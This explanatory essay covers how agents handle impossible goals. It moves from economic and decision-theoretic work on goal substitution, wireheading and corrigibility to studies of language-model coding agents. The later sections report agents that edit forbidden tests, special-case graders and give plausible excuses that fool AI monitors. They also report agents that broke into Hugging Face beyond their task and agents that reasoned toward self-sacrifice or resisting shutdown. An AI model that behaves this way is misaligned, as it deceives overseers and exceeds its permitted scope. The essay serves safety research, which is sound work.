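An agent that replaces an impossible goal with the nearest achievable one has to decide what "nearest" means. Keeping as much of the ideal as possible can be a mistake. In their 1956 theory of the second best, the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if one condition of an ideal outcome cannot be met, meeting all the others is not, in general, the best remaining option.

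Suppose the ideal is an industry that is both clean and competitive. When the industry makes Q units, it can sell them at a price of 100 − Q. Each unit costs 20 to make and causes pollution damage of *d*. The net benefit to society is then

B(Q) = (80 − d) × Q − Q²/2

Competing firms expand production until the price falls to 20, so they make 80 units. A monopolist makes the largest profit by producing only 40. The table shows the net benefit in each case.

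| | Clean (d = 0) | Polluting (d = 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 3,200 | 0 |
| Monopoly | 2,400 | 800 |

If the industry is clean, competition is better because a monopolist produces too little. But if nobody can prevent the pollution, breaking up the monopoly reduces the benefit from 800 to 0, because the extra production does more harm than good. A polluting, competitive industry is therefore worse than a polluting monopoly, even though it more closely resembles the ideal of a clean, competitive industry.

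This happens because the best level of production, 80 − d, depends on the damage. Competition is right for a clean industry but may be wrong for a dirty one, although with damage of 10 per unit it would still be better, by 2,400 to 2,000. The theory therefore gives an agent a reason to work out its best option again, but no general reason to abandon the other conditions.

In simpler cases too, the most similar substitute may not serve the original purpose, so an agent needs to know what that purpose was. Arbital raises the question of whether to bring lemonade to someone who asks for orange juice when there is none in the refrigerator. Lemonade may be the most similar drink, but if it is sugar-free and the person has low blood sugar, a few sweets will help more.

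### Making the goal easy

If an agent can rewrite its goal, it could choose one that it has already achieved. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface. The agent can type a command instead of a move and replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. After that, it only has to stop anyone from changing the function back.

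Whether the agent does this depends on how it evaluates the future. Suppose it gets an average reward of 0.5 per move if it plays properly and nothing if it stops caring about chess. Suppose also that each move counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. Playing properly forever is worth 5, and getting a reward of 1 on every move forever is worth 10. The last two columns show the case where the agent gets no reward however it plays.

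| How the agent evaluates the future | Keep the goal | Switch | Keep a hopeless goal | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the utility function it will have then | 5 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| By its present one, ignoring how the switch affects its play | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| By its present one, allowing for that effect | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Everitt and colleagues distinguish three types of agent. The first switches goals because it expects to be satisfied afterwards. The second is indifferent and might switch by accident. The third foresees the effects of a change and judges them by its present goal, and they conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless only for this type. But even this agent loses nothing by switching if its present goal cannot be achieved.

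An agent can also interfere with the measure of its success, which is known as wireheading. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a machine with a memory unit that records its progress towards a goal as a number, which the machine discovers it can raise directly. Miller and colleagues argue that the machine hasn't changed its goal, because it had only ever been trying to raise the number, and that its designers were mistaken about what the goal was.

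De Blanc notes that defining a goal in terms of what an agent observes would avoid ontological crises, since the possible observations stay the same when the agent's model changes. He rejects this approach because designers care about the world outside the agent. An agent that pursues a reward signal might manipulate the signal instead of changing the world.

Organisations do something similar with targets. A hospital that can't treat every patient within an hour might redefine "treated" as "greeted by a nurse", and meet its target while patients wait as long as before. It could instead give up the target and treat the most urgent cases first. This would help patients more, though the hospital's statistics would look worse.

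### Changing a goal in order to achieve it

Miller and colleagues also describe cases in which an agent's present goal gives it good reasons to adopt another. Other agents may be able to see its goal and treat it differently because of it, so changing the goal can achieve more than acting differently while keeping the goal. Suppose two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that visibly hates receiving less than $80 will probably get $80, but two such agents would both get nothing.

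In a stranger example, a paperclip maker expects to meet enemies, so it openly changes its utility function to make itself hate green paperclips. The enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which produces more paperclips, as it wanted before the change.

Revising its goal could even let an agent achieve an original goal that seemed impossible. Suppose a neighbouring thumbtack maker has the extra metal that the paperclip maker needs to make 2,000 clips, but will share it only with a machine that also values thumbtacks. If the paperclip maker came to value thumbtacks and still made the 2,000 clips, its score under the original goal would rise from 0 to 1. Whether a goal is achievable can therefore depend on whether the agent can change itself.

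But a series of such changes can defeat the original goal. In another example from Miller and colleagues, a paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker form an alliance, and each changes its goal to give equal weight to both products. They then meet a more powerful machine whose goal is more thumbtacks and fewer paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt that goal. The numbers below are illustrative.

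| Option | Clips | Thumbtacks | Value under the first goal (clips only) | Value under the second goal (average of both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay separate | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Form the alliance | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Fight the third machine | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Accept its goal | 0 | 400 | 0 | 200 |

Joining the alliance serves the paperclip maker's first goal, and accepting the third machine's terms serves its second. Yet it ends up with no paperclips and a goal of getting rid of them. To prevent this, it could change its goal the first time only on the condition that it never accepts a later change that is worse by its original goal. But allies may not trust a machine that still rejects changes based on its old goal.

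### Who decides whether a revision is faithful

Goal drift is a change over time in what an agent pursues, away from the goal its designers gave it. Researchers have measured it in language models. To distinguish drift from a faithful reinterpretation, we can ask whether the agent would have made the same change if the new goal had been harder to achieve. The people who valued caloric had a reason to return to warmth even if warmth was harder to produce, whereas the hospital's only reason to redefine "treated" was that it made the target easier to meet. Comparing the new goal with the original, not just the most recent one, also helps because small changes can add up, as they could for the flat buyer who kept lowering her aspiration levels.

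An agent working for someone else may not know enough to apply either test. A travel assistant that can't find a direct flight doesn't know whether the client wanted one to save time or because they are afraid of take-offs. The client, who knows the reason, should normally decide what to do instead. An agent with a strong reason to preserve its goal might resist that decision.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) proposes a way to remove an agent's resistance to having its goal changed. Designers may need to change a goal because they specified it badly, the agent learned it wrongly, or they now want something else. Hudson calls a goal corrigible if it gives the agent no incentive to avoid changes made through designated channels. The method lets the agent refuse an update without penalty, but rewards each action as if the agent had refused and adds a small bonus for accepting.

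In Hudson's example, an agent crosses a grid to reach a target and may receive a shutdown signal on the way. It can first detour to a button that blocks the signal. The values below are illustrative and use a bonus of 0.1.

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight there, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight there, accept shutdown | 6 | 10.1 |
| Block the signal first, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
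| Block the signal first, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

Refusing to shut down is the agent's best option under the original goal, but under the transformed goal it does best to go straight to the target and accept a shutdown if the signal comes. Hudson also wants to prevent goal tampering, where an agent changes its own goal because it expects a higher reward afterwards. The method therefore gives the reward when the agent selects an action, before the action can change anything.

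This protection is weaker for an agent with an all-or-nothing goal that it can't achieve. If a wall makes the target unreachable, every action is worth 0 under the original goal, including the detour to the button. The transformed agent then gets 0.1 for accepting updates whether or not it has blocked the signal, so it has no reason to leave the button alone. Hudson acknowledges that the method doesn't discourage an agent from preventing updates when it loses no utility by doing so, and says designers should make sure that interference lowers utility at least slightly. For this agent, interference won't lower utility unless the utility function includes a separate penalty.

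## Whether a proof of impossibility settles the matter for the agent

If an agent gives success a probability of exactly zero, the possibility of success adds nothing to the value of any option, however much success would be worth. But if the probability is even one in 10^50, a fanatical agent, or one with an all-or-nothing goal, may still give up a great deal for that chance. So it matters whether an argument can ever justify a probability of exactly zero, and what the agent should do if none can.

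### Proofs, physical laws and conjectures

A mathematical proof is the best reason to call a goal impossible. No future discovery will let a student divide every angle into three equal parts with only a compass and an unmarked straightedge. But a proof covers only the task it describes. The division becomes possible with two marks on the straightedge, so someone who just wants the angle divided should check whether the theorem applies to their goal.

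A proof that a goal is physically impossible depends on a theory that may be wrong. Krauss and Starkman's case against eternal life, for example, assumes present-day cosmology. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old, which made a much older Earth look impossible. The calculation left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had discovered yet.

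Other goals seem impossible only because experts believe an unproved conjecture. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was such a conjecture until October 2026. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of values to *n* true-or-false variables meets every condition on a list, where each condition involves at most three variables. Trying all the assignments takes about 2^n steps. According to the hypothesis, for some constant *c* above zero, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. Computer scientists widely assumed this and used it to argue that many other problems have no fast solution.

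Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, reported the refutation the day after the AI company OpenAI announced it. Anthropic, a rival company, published its own algorithm in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The exponent in its running time grows more slowly than *n*, so for any positive *c* it falls below *cn* once the problem is large enough. One of Anthropic's AI models found the result, and a version written in Lean 4 lets a computer check every step. An agent that wanted such an algorithm but mistook the hypothesis for a proof that none existed would have had no reason to look for one.

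Although the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) was false, OpenAI's algorithm hardly helps someone who wants to solve real 3-SAT problems faster. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm just tries every assignment unless the problem has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which no computer could store.

It can also be hard to tell a proof from a conjecture. A journal article claimed to prove that the general Boolean satisfiability problem (SAT) needs at least 2^(δn) steps for any δ between 0 and 1. Allender and Williams (2025), in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, replied that the argument falls far short of a proof because it makes an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms. This mistake is easy to make because any proof that a task is impossible has to cover methods nobody has thought of.

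### The chance that the argument is wrong

When an expert calculates that an event has a probability of one in a billion, that is the probability if the expert's argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that the chance of a flaw in the argument may be far greater than one in a billion. Let X be the event and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then:

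P(X) = P(X, given A) × P(A) + P(X, given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and that the catastrophe would have a one in a thousand chance of happening if so. This gives

P(X) = 10^−9 × 0.999 + 10^−3 × 10^−3 ≈ 1.001 × 10^−6

The risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

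An argument that X is impossible makes the first term zero but does not change the second. With the same figures, an agent that has seen a proof that its goal is impossible should still give success a one in a million chance. The paperclip maker's remaining credence was also one in a million, which was enough to make it choose the fast run under goal (b).

Experts may make errors more often than one time in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite research on biomedical journals, which had retracted about six papers in 100,000. According to a statistical model, the retraction rate would be between one in a thousand and one in a hundred if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them.

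Longer arguments have more steps that could be wrong. A safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, used about 30 steps to conclude that the yearly risk of destroying the Earth was below two in a billion. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of a flaw somewhere in the argument was about 0.3%. It did have a flaw, which nobody noticed until the collider had been running for five years. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, although nobody would be around to observe its destruction. The corrected estimate was still tiny, at less than one in a trillion per year. A flaw in an argument doesn't make its conclusion false, which is why the formula needs a separate figure for P(X, given not A).

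Very small probabilities therefore mean little by themselves. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist put the risk of a black-hole disaster at another collider below one in 10^40. No human argument is reliable enough to support a figure that small on its own.

Medical papers are a poor guide to mathematics, and a computer check removes most of the risk of a mistake in the reasoning. But a checked proof can still prove the wrong statement. Szeider therefore compared OpenAI's Lean statement with the result it was meant to express and found it correct, though for a slightly weaker bound.

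A second argument for impossibility also lowers the agent's credence in success, if it is independent of the first. If each argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the chance of success given that both are flawed is still one in a thousand, the agent's credence in success falls to one in a billion. Further proofs would never reduce it to zero, so they wouldn't stop an agent that values only success.

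One objection is that the argument proves too much, since nobody can be certain that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. Doubts about impossibility proofs cancel only partly. If the theorem about dividing angles were wrong, a student would have no idea which construction works, so the doubt gives her no reason to prefer one attempt to another. But it does give her some reason to try, and more reason to recheck the proof. The paperclip maker, by contrast, knows exactly which plan would succeed if the measurement of its matter were wrong.

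Ord and colleagues accept that their argument may be wrong. Even if there is a 90% chance that people should take such reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion risk rises to about one in ten million.

### An agent that is certain of every theorem

Standard probability theory does not allow doubt about mathematics. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. A theorem is true whatever else is true, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies every theorem. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues point out in *Logical Induction* (2016) that a perfect Bayesian (a reasoner whose beliefs obey the laws of probability exactly) must therefore be as sure of every theorem as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

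An agent that knew every mathematical truth would never gamble on a mathematical impossibility. It would have given zero credence to trisecting an arbitrary angle with a compass and straightedge even before anyone had proved this impossible, and it would already know whether the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. But it could still be unsure whether a theorem applies to its situation. Arithmetic rules out making 2,000 clips from only enough matter for 1,000, but the agent has to measure how much matter it has.

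Real agents are uncertain about mathematics too, because thinking takes time. Someone who knows how to calculate the 87,653rd digit of π, but hasn't done it, can reasonably assign a 10% probability to the digit being 7. A perfect Bayesian can't assign such a probability, so a limited agent can't use it as a guide to how confident to be before or just after seeing a proof.

### How credence in a proved statement approaches one

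Garrabrant and colleagues designed a reasoner whose beliefs about mathematics improve as it thinks. They treat its probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents represents a probability of 30%. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems one by one. The market is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet this condition.

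Suppose the slow process has proved a goal impossible, but the price of "the goal is impossible" settles at 99 cents. A trader could then buy a share every day, knowing it is worth $1, and make a cent a day forever without risk. Since no trader can do this to a logical inductor, the price must approach $1. The gap between the price and $1 is the probability the agent still assigns to success, so that probability must shrink towards zero.

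A logical inductor can also dismiss a goal before the proof arrives. Given an endless series of impossible goals that a simple program could list, it eventually assigns each new one almost no chance of success, even if the proofs keep getting longer. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough of them.

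These results describe what happens in the long run and give no useful limit on how long it takes to get there. A logical inductor would still meet the definition if someone set all its beliefs to zero on its 23rd day. The algorithm is also far too slow to use, and it forms beliefs but doesn't choose actions.

An agent that cares about the effort each attempt takes will eventually stop trying as its doubt that the goal is impossible shrinks, because the remaining chance of success will no longer justify another attempt. An agent that values only success will keep trying as long as any doubt remains.

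The doubt shrinks with time only because the process that works out theorems never makes a mistake. Waiting doesn't remove the kind of doubt Ord and colleagues describe, so the agent has to check the argument again or find another one.

### Agents that act on proofs

Some theorists have studied agents that don't use probabilities at all. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011), the agent is a program that knows its own code and the code of the world it lives in. UDT stands for updateless decision theory, which was designed for cases where the world may respond to a prediction of the agent's choice. The agent consults an oracle, an imaginary device that can always tell whether a statement has a proof. For each action *a*, it looks for a proof of a statement of this form:

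if the agent takes action *a*, its utility is *u*

It then takes the action with the highest *u*.

Suppose the paperclip maker works like this, has goal (b), and can prove that there is matter for only 1,000 clips. It then proves that every plan has utility 0, so the tie-break decides what it does. The agent in Benson-Tilsen's *UDT with Known Search Order* (2014) takes the highest-numbered of the tied actions, so the machine would make the fast run if that were last on its list. The one-in-a-million doubt no longer affects its choice, because the machine acts on what follows from its axioms and gives no weight to the chance that they are wrong about the world.

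Fallenstein's *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* discusses a satisficer that takes an action only if it has proved that the action will achieve its goal. If the goal is impossible and the agent's reasoning is sound, it never finds such a proof, so it never acts. Its designer doesn't need a rule for choosing among equally ranked actions, but does have to decide what "not acting" means for a machine that is already running.

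### The five and ten problem

A valid proof that an action will fail can also mislead an agent about a goal it could easily achieve. Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It should prove that taking $5 gets it $5 and taking $10 gets it $10, then take the $10.

The trouble arises because logic counts "if P, then Q" as true whenever P is false. If the agent can prove that it won't take the $10, it can also prove both "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" and "if the agent takes the $10, it gets a million dollars". Neither statement helps it work out what it would get by taking the $10.

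The agent can get into this position through a result called Löb's theorem. In a formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic, if there is a proof that "if P is provable, then P is true", there is also a proof of P. Let P be "the agent takes the $5". Benson-Tilsen sets out the reasoning:

1. Suppose P is provable.
2. Then it is also provable that the agent doesn't take the $10, because it can take only one.
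3. So "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" is provable as well.
4. If the agent's search reaches this proof before the sensible one, it compares $5 with nothing and takes the $5.

This shows that if P is provable, then P is true. The agent's formal system can also prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem P is provable, and the agent takes the $5. Every proof involved is valid. Because the agent never takes the $10, it never tests its belief that the $10 would bring nothing.

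Step 4 requires the agent to know the order in which it searches for proofs. Without a condition like this, it could prove in the same way that it takes the $10, a contradiction. But the condition is plausible. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) describes a specific program that receives a valid proof from a badly designed proof-finder and takes the worse option because of it. If calculating the better option's value takes many steps, the misleading proof can be much shorter than the sensible one because it skips the calculation. An agent that looks for short proofs first might then find the misleading one by accident.

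The same thing could happen to the paperclip maker in the world with enough matter for 2,000 clips. If it proved that it wouldn't make the fast run, it could also prove that the fast run would give it a utility of 0. Its goal would then look impossible, even though only its own choice prevented it from achieving the goal.

Slepnev's agent avoids this with a rule suggested by Vladimir Nesov, called "playing chicken with the universe". The agent first checks whether it can prove that it won't take some action. If it can, it takes that action immediately. This would make the proof's conclusion false, so a sound system can't contain any such proof, and the misleading "if" statements never arise. Benson-Tilsen showed that, for this class of agents, the only search order guaranteed to find the best action works in much the same way, starting with proofs of the highest possible utility.

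One drawback of the rule is that the agent deliberately limits what it knows about itself, and Benson-Tilsen notes that the agent might remove the rule if it could edit its own code. If the agent's axioms were unsound, the rule could also make it do something it had good reason to avoid. The rule does not help when the goal really is impossible. The machine's three plans still score 0 each, although the zeros now reflect what the plans would do.

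Fallenstein points out that the satisficer doesn't need the rule, because it has to prove something only about the action it actually takes, and for that action the "if" part is true. The problem returns if the satisficer has a fallback and switches only when it can prove another action would be better, because it then has to reason about what would happen if it took the option it rejects.

Using probabilities instead of proofs doesn't remove the problem. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes the same failure in agents that use logical inductors. These agents may have no evidence about actions they never take. One attempted fix is to make the agent occasionally try every action at random, which could be dangerous if one of the actions is wrecking the factory.

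### Goals that no proof can settle

An agent may be unable to prove that its goal is impossible, even when it is. Suppose an agent reasons with the Peano axioms, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and its goal is to find a contradiction in them. If the axioms are consistent, the search will never succeed. But Kurt Gödel proved that if axioms of this kind are consistent, their consistency can't be proved from them, so the agent can never prove that its search will fail.

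Slepnev's version of the agent that acts on proofs needs a proven utility for every action, and it makes no choice if any action lacks one. Even stopping without a choice depends on the oracle, which can report that no proof exists. A real program would keep looking, so it needs a time limit.

A logical inductor can always give a probability, but in these cases its credence in success doesn't shrink to zero. A trader with $1 could buy a share in "the search succeeds" when the price falls to 50 cents, another at 25 cents, another at 12.5 cents, and so on. If the price fell to zero, the trader would end up with unlimited shares for $1 in total. Because no proof ever shows these shares to be worthless, this would count as exploiting the market. The price must therefore stay above some positive level, which can be lower for statements that take a longer program to write down.

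This remaining credence is misleading, though it would keep an agent searching forever if the agent valued success equally whenever it came and lost nothing by searching. A successful search proves that the thing exists, so if the axioms can't settle whether a search will succeed, it won't. The probability stays positive because the axioms allow "non-standard" numbers, which are larger than any number the agent could count to. A search that succeeded only after a non-standard number of steps would be useless. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) notes that a market that paid out only when someone proved a statement would instead measure provability, which is more useful to an agent deciding whether to keep searching.

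The agent needs to know its chance of success by a certain time. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that if a program never stops, a logical inductor eventually gives almost no probability to its stopping within any time limit that a computer could calculate, even though the inductor can't rule out that the program will stop one day.

This suggests a stopping rule based on time and resources. Suppose success is worth 1,000 units, each day of searching uses 1 unit, and the agent's credence that the search will ever succeed stays at 5%. The expected benefit of searching is then at most 50 units. A plan to search for up to *k* days uses at least 0.95*k* units on average, because there is a 95% chance that the agent will search on all *k* days without success. So no plan to search for more than 52 further days is worthwhile. Once the chance of success within those 52 days falls below 0.1%, the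 expected benefit is less than the 1 unit that the first day would use, and the agent should stop.

The agent can follow this rule without ever learning whether its goal was impossible. But it will sometimes give up on a search that would have succeeded, because nobody is likely to watch a program long enough to tell whether it will stop after an enormous time or never stop.

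## What language-model agents do with impossible tasks

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, such as GPT or Claude, chooses actions like editing files and running code. Researchers have given such agents tasks they can't complete without breaking their instructions. The results show what particular models tend to do, but they don't test any theorem about rational choice, because the tasks are finite and nobody has shown that the models maximise a utility function.

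No plan would have let the paperclip maker produce 2,000 clips, but a coding agent can often get a passing score without doing the intended work, by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Researchers call this reward hacking. If an agent is in effect pursuing the score, its goal is achievable by cheating. From the outside, such an agent looks the same as one that tried to follow its instructions and abandoned them when it found that it couldn't.

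### Tests that contradict the task

Most of the evidence comes from one set of tasks, *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), which alters two existing collections of programming problems. LiveCodeBench consists of short, self-contained puzzles, and SWE-bench consists of repairs to real open-source programs. Each problem has a written description of what the code should do and a set of tests that check whether it does.

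Suppose the task is to write a function that doubles a number, and a test checks that 2 gives 4. The "one-off" version changes the expected answer to 5. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds another whose expected answer is 5, so the new test contradicts both the original test and the task description.

The agents had instructions to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. Correct code always fails an altered test, so an agent that passes must have broken the instructions. Researchers can therefore count violations without judging what an agent intended.

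This works only if the altered tests are impossible to pass honestly. For SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues ran the known correct repair and an empty repair against the altered tests, and removed any task where either passed. They had no standard solutions for checking the LiveCodeBench tasks. They ended up with 349 SWE-bench tasks and 103 LiveCodeBench tasks, each in both versions.

GPT-5, the strongest model tested, cheated on 54% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks and 76% of the one-off ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Newer models have replaced GPT-5, so these figures are out of date, but later researchers have reused the tasks.

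### Extreme action

Some models edited the tests, although the instructions forbade it. Others wrote code that recognised a test and returned the expected answer. Both are mild forms of extreme action, since the agent breaks a rule to get the only result that earns a score.

More capable models generally cheated more in Zhong and colleagues' experiments, but that pattern did not hold in *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026), which gave LiveCodeBench tasks to three Claude models about a year later. Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 180 impossible tasks (22%), while the stronger Opus 5.5 cheated on 5 of 180 (3%) and the smaller Haiku 5.5 on 2 of 120 (2%). All the cheating was on one-off tasks. No model passed a conflicting task, where fitting the code to one wrong answer isn't enough.

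In a much more serious case in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had been running them on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program using one specified weakness. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that impossible tasks drove agents to search widely for ways to cheat the scorer. The attack grew out of that search, and the agents seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked.

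OpenAI's report also linked the cheating to the models' conclusion that some tasks were impossible, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Reece (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents rarely "gave up" and that some turned to riskier strategies as they put in more reasoning effort. One agent recognised that the attack was outside the scope of its task but continued, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it". Wijk and colleagues found no agent that alerted a human.

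Some agents believed that the scorer would disqualify them whatever they did next. Other agents recruited them for experiments that might end their runs but would help the group. One recruit reasoned that its utility was "maybe already near zero" and that sacrificing itself was therefore rational. The paperclip maker was in a similar position because its goal was all-or-nothing.

We can't tell from the incident how much of the behaviour was due to impossibility. Nobody ran the same agents on solvable tasks alone, and about 95% of the agents involved used a single unreleased research model. Wijk and colleagues also relied on AI agents to analyse most of the records, and caught those agents making mistakes.

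### Stopping and reporting

Other agents stop or tell someone about the problem. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) studied this choice in GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Zhang used seven tasks from the conflicting version of SWE-bench. Each contained a real fault that the agent could repair and a test that no correct repair would satisfy. Unlike Zhong and colleagues, Zhang told the agents at the start that they couldn't satisfy the tests by changing the program.

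Zhang also varied what the agents were told about other agents and permission. The table gives totals for the runs of all three models under three combinations of instructions and tools.

| Additional information | Runs | Runs in which the agent edited the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 0 |
| Another agent edited the test and went unpunished | 53 | 0 |
| Another agent edited the test and had its edit reversed as a violation | 51 | 0 |
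| A forged message gave permission to edit the test | 52 | 3 |

None of the 150 runs without the forged permission had a violation. If the runs were independent, a true violation rate above about 2% would be unlikely, but they all used the same seven tasks. Each model had only two to seven runs under any one combination of conditions, so the study provides little evidence about small differences between models.

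The models did differ in whether they reported the problem. Under Zhang's strict instructions, Fable reported it to a human in all 53 runs, while Sol did so in 10 of 53. Under ImpossibleBench's wording, which instructs an agent to stop if it finds a flawed test, Fable reported it in only 6 of 28 runs and usually just stopped. Both responses follow the rules, but the owner learns that the test needs fixing only if the agent reports it.

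Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found another model that reported reliably. Vaid ran 17 experiments in which 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each new round, worked on LiveCodeBench puzzles with a faulty test. Vaid told every agent not to cheat and let it write "ABORT" with an explanation if it couldn't complete the task. In one experiment, the agents could also see a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 of these cases.

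Some agents keep working until they run out of turns, without cheating or giving up. In 117 of Ghosh's 570 baseline runs, most of them on impossible tasks, the agent reached the 30-turn limit. A person paying for the computing time would probably have preferred that the agent stop and report the problem.

Agents can also cheat and then report it when asked. After agents had passed, Ghosh asked them for a final report, including anything the user should know. In all 55 cases of cheating, the agent admitted that it had fitted its code to the faulty test. But that request invited disclosure, and Sonnet and Opus had not volunteered the information in any of their 52 cases while working.

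### Reinterpreting the task

An agent can also change what counts as success. In one of Zhong and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to make a program use new names for some of its settings instead of outdated ones, but the altered test expected an outdated name to take priority when both were present. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that passed the test and justified it as keeping the program compatible with older software. Another model checking for cheating accepted this explanation. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether Opus had made up an excuse or misunderstood the task.

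Such explanations make cheating harder to detect. The AI monitors in that study caught 86–89% of cheating on the short puzzles, but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks, where a change can have many plausible purposes.

Reinterpreting an impossible task is sometimes reasonable. In a pilot study, Ghosh gave a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, programs with one contradictory test. When the instructions didn't forbid editing tests, the model edited the contradictory one in 9 of 12 runs, declared the task done and disclosed the edit, once describing it as a typo fix. A programmer might do the same, and an owner who reads the report can undo the change. When the instructions forbade editing tests and asked the model to say if they couldn't all pass, it reported failure in all 12 runs.

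The results don't show whether a model sincerely believed its new reading of the task. If an agent reinterprets tasks in good faith, its new reading should sometimes make the task harder or leave it unfinished, as when the agent repairs the real fault and lets the bad test fail. Opus 4.1's reading made the test pass, which we would expect from either an honest misunderstanding or a search for a way to pass.

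### What moves a model from one response to another

Small changes to the setting can have very large effects. The figures below are cheating rates on ImpossibleBench tasks.

| Change | Model | Before | After | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can pass the task to a human | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Agent can pass the task to a human | o3 | 49% | 12% | Zhong and colleagues |
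| Strictest instructions replace the loosest | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Notice that an AI will review the session | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 37% | 13% | Ghosh |
| Notice that the session is recorded | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 37% | 10% | Ghosh |
| Rule against fitting code to the tests | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 37% | 2% | Ghosh |
| Statement that passing code is accepted | gpt-5.6-luna | 6% | 44% | Vaid |
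| One accepted cheat in a shared record | gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | Vaid |
| Warning from an honest teammate | gpt-5.6-luna | 64% | 21% | Vaid |

**Exit options.** GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the tasks despite instructions to stop and explain, but it also kept receiving failed test results and prompts to try again. The researchers then let it end its run immediately by submitting a set phrase that called for a human. GPT-5 cheated much less with this option, possibly because it now had a way to finish that it could achieve. The option made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1. Every agent in Vaid's experiments could also abort, but most of those that saw an accepted cheat still copied it.

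The loosest instructions told GPT-5 to follow the description and pass all the tests, which was impossible. The strictest told it to stop if a test was wrong, and not to change the code just to pass that test. The stricter wording greatly reduced cheating on the short puzzles, but on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks it lowered GPT-5's cheating rate only from 66% to 54%.

In Ghosh's experiments, adding a single sentence removed most of Sonnet's cheating, with no measurable loss of honest work. Avoiding detection doesn't fully explain this, because the most effective sentence stated a rule and didn't mention an observer. Ghosh also told Sonnet that its session was recorded, but gave it a second tool for running commands and falsely said that nobody recorded what it did there. If the notice about recording had only led Sonnet to hide its cheating, the cheating should have moved to the second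 tool. Sonnet cheated on only 4 of 60 tasks, and never through that tool.

In Vaid's experiments, 7% of gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated when working alone. Agents in teams could open a file showing their teammates' code from the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The rise from 7% to 94% has more than one cause. The team instructions also stated that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests. Agents working alone whose instructions included this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, without having seen any other agent cheat. Team agents whose instructions left it out cheated in 4 of 68.

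Agents might copy a teammate's cheat because it seems permitted or because it shows them how to pass. Vaid found evidence for both. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%, so the accepted label mattered. But 68% is still high, and in another experiment 59 of 172 agents cheated even though an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat they saw. A warning in the team's chat greatly reduced cheating when the record didn't label the cheat as accepted, but when it did, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning.

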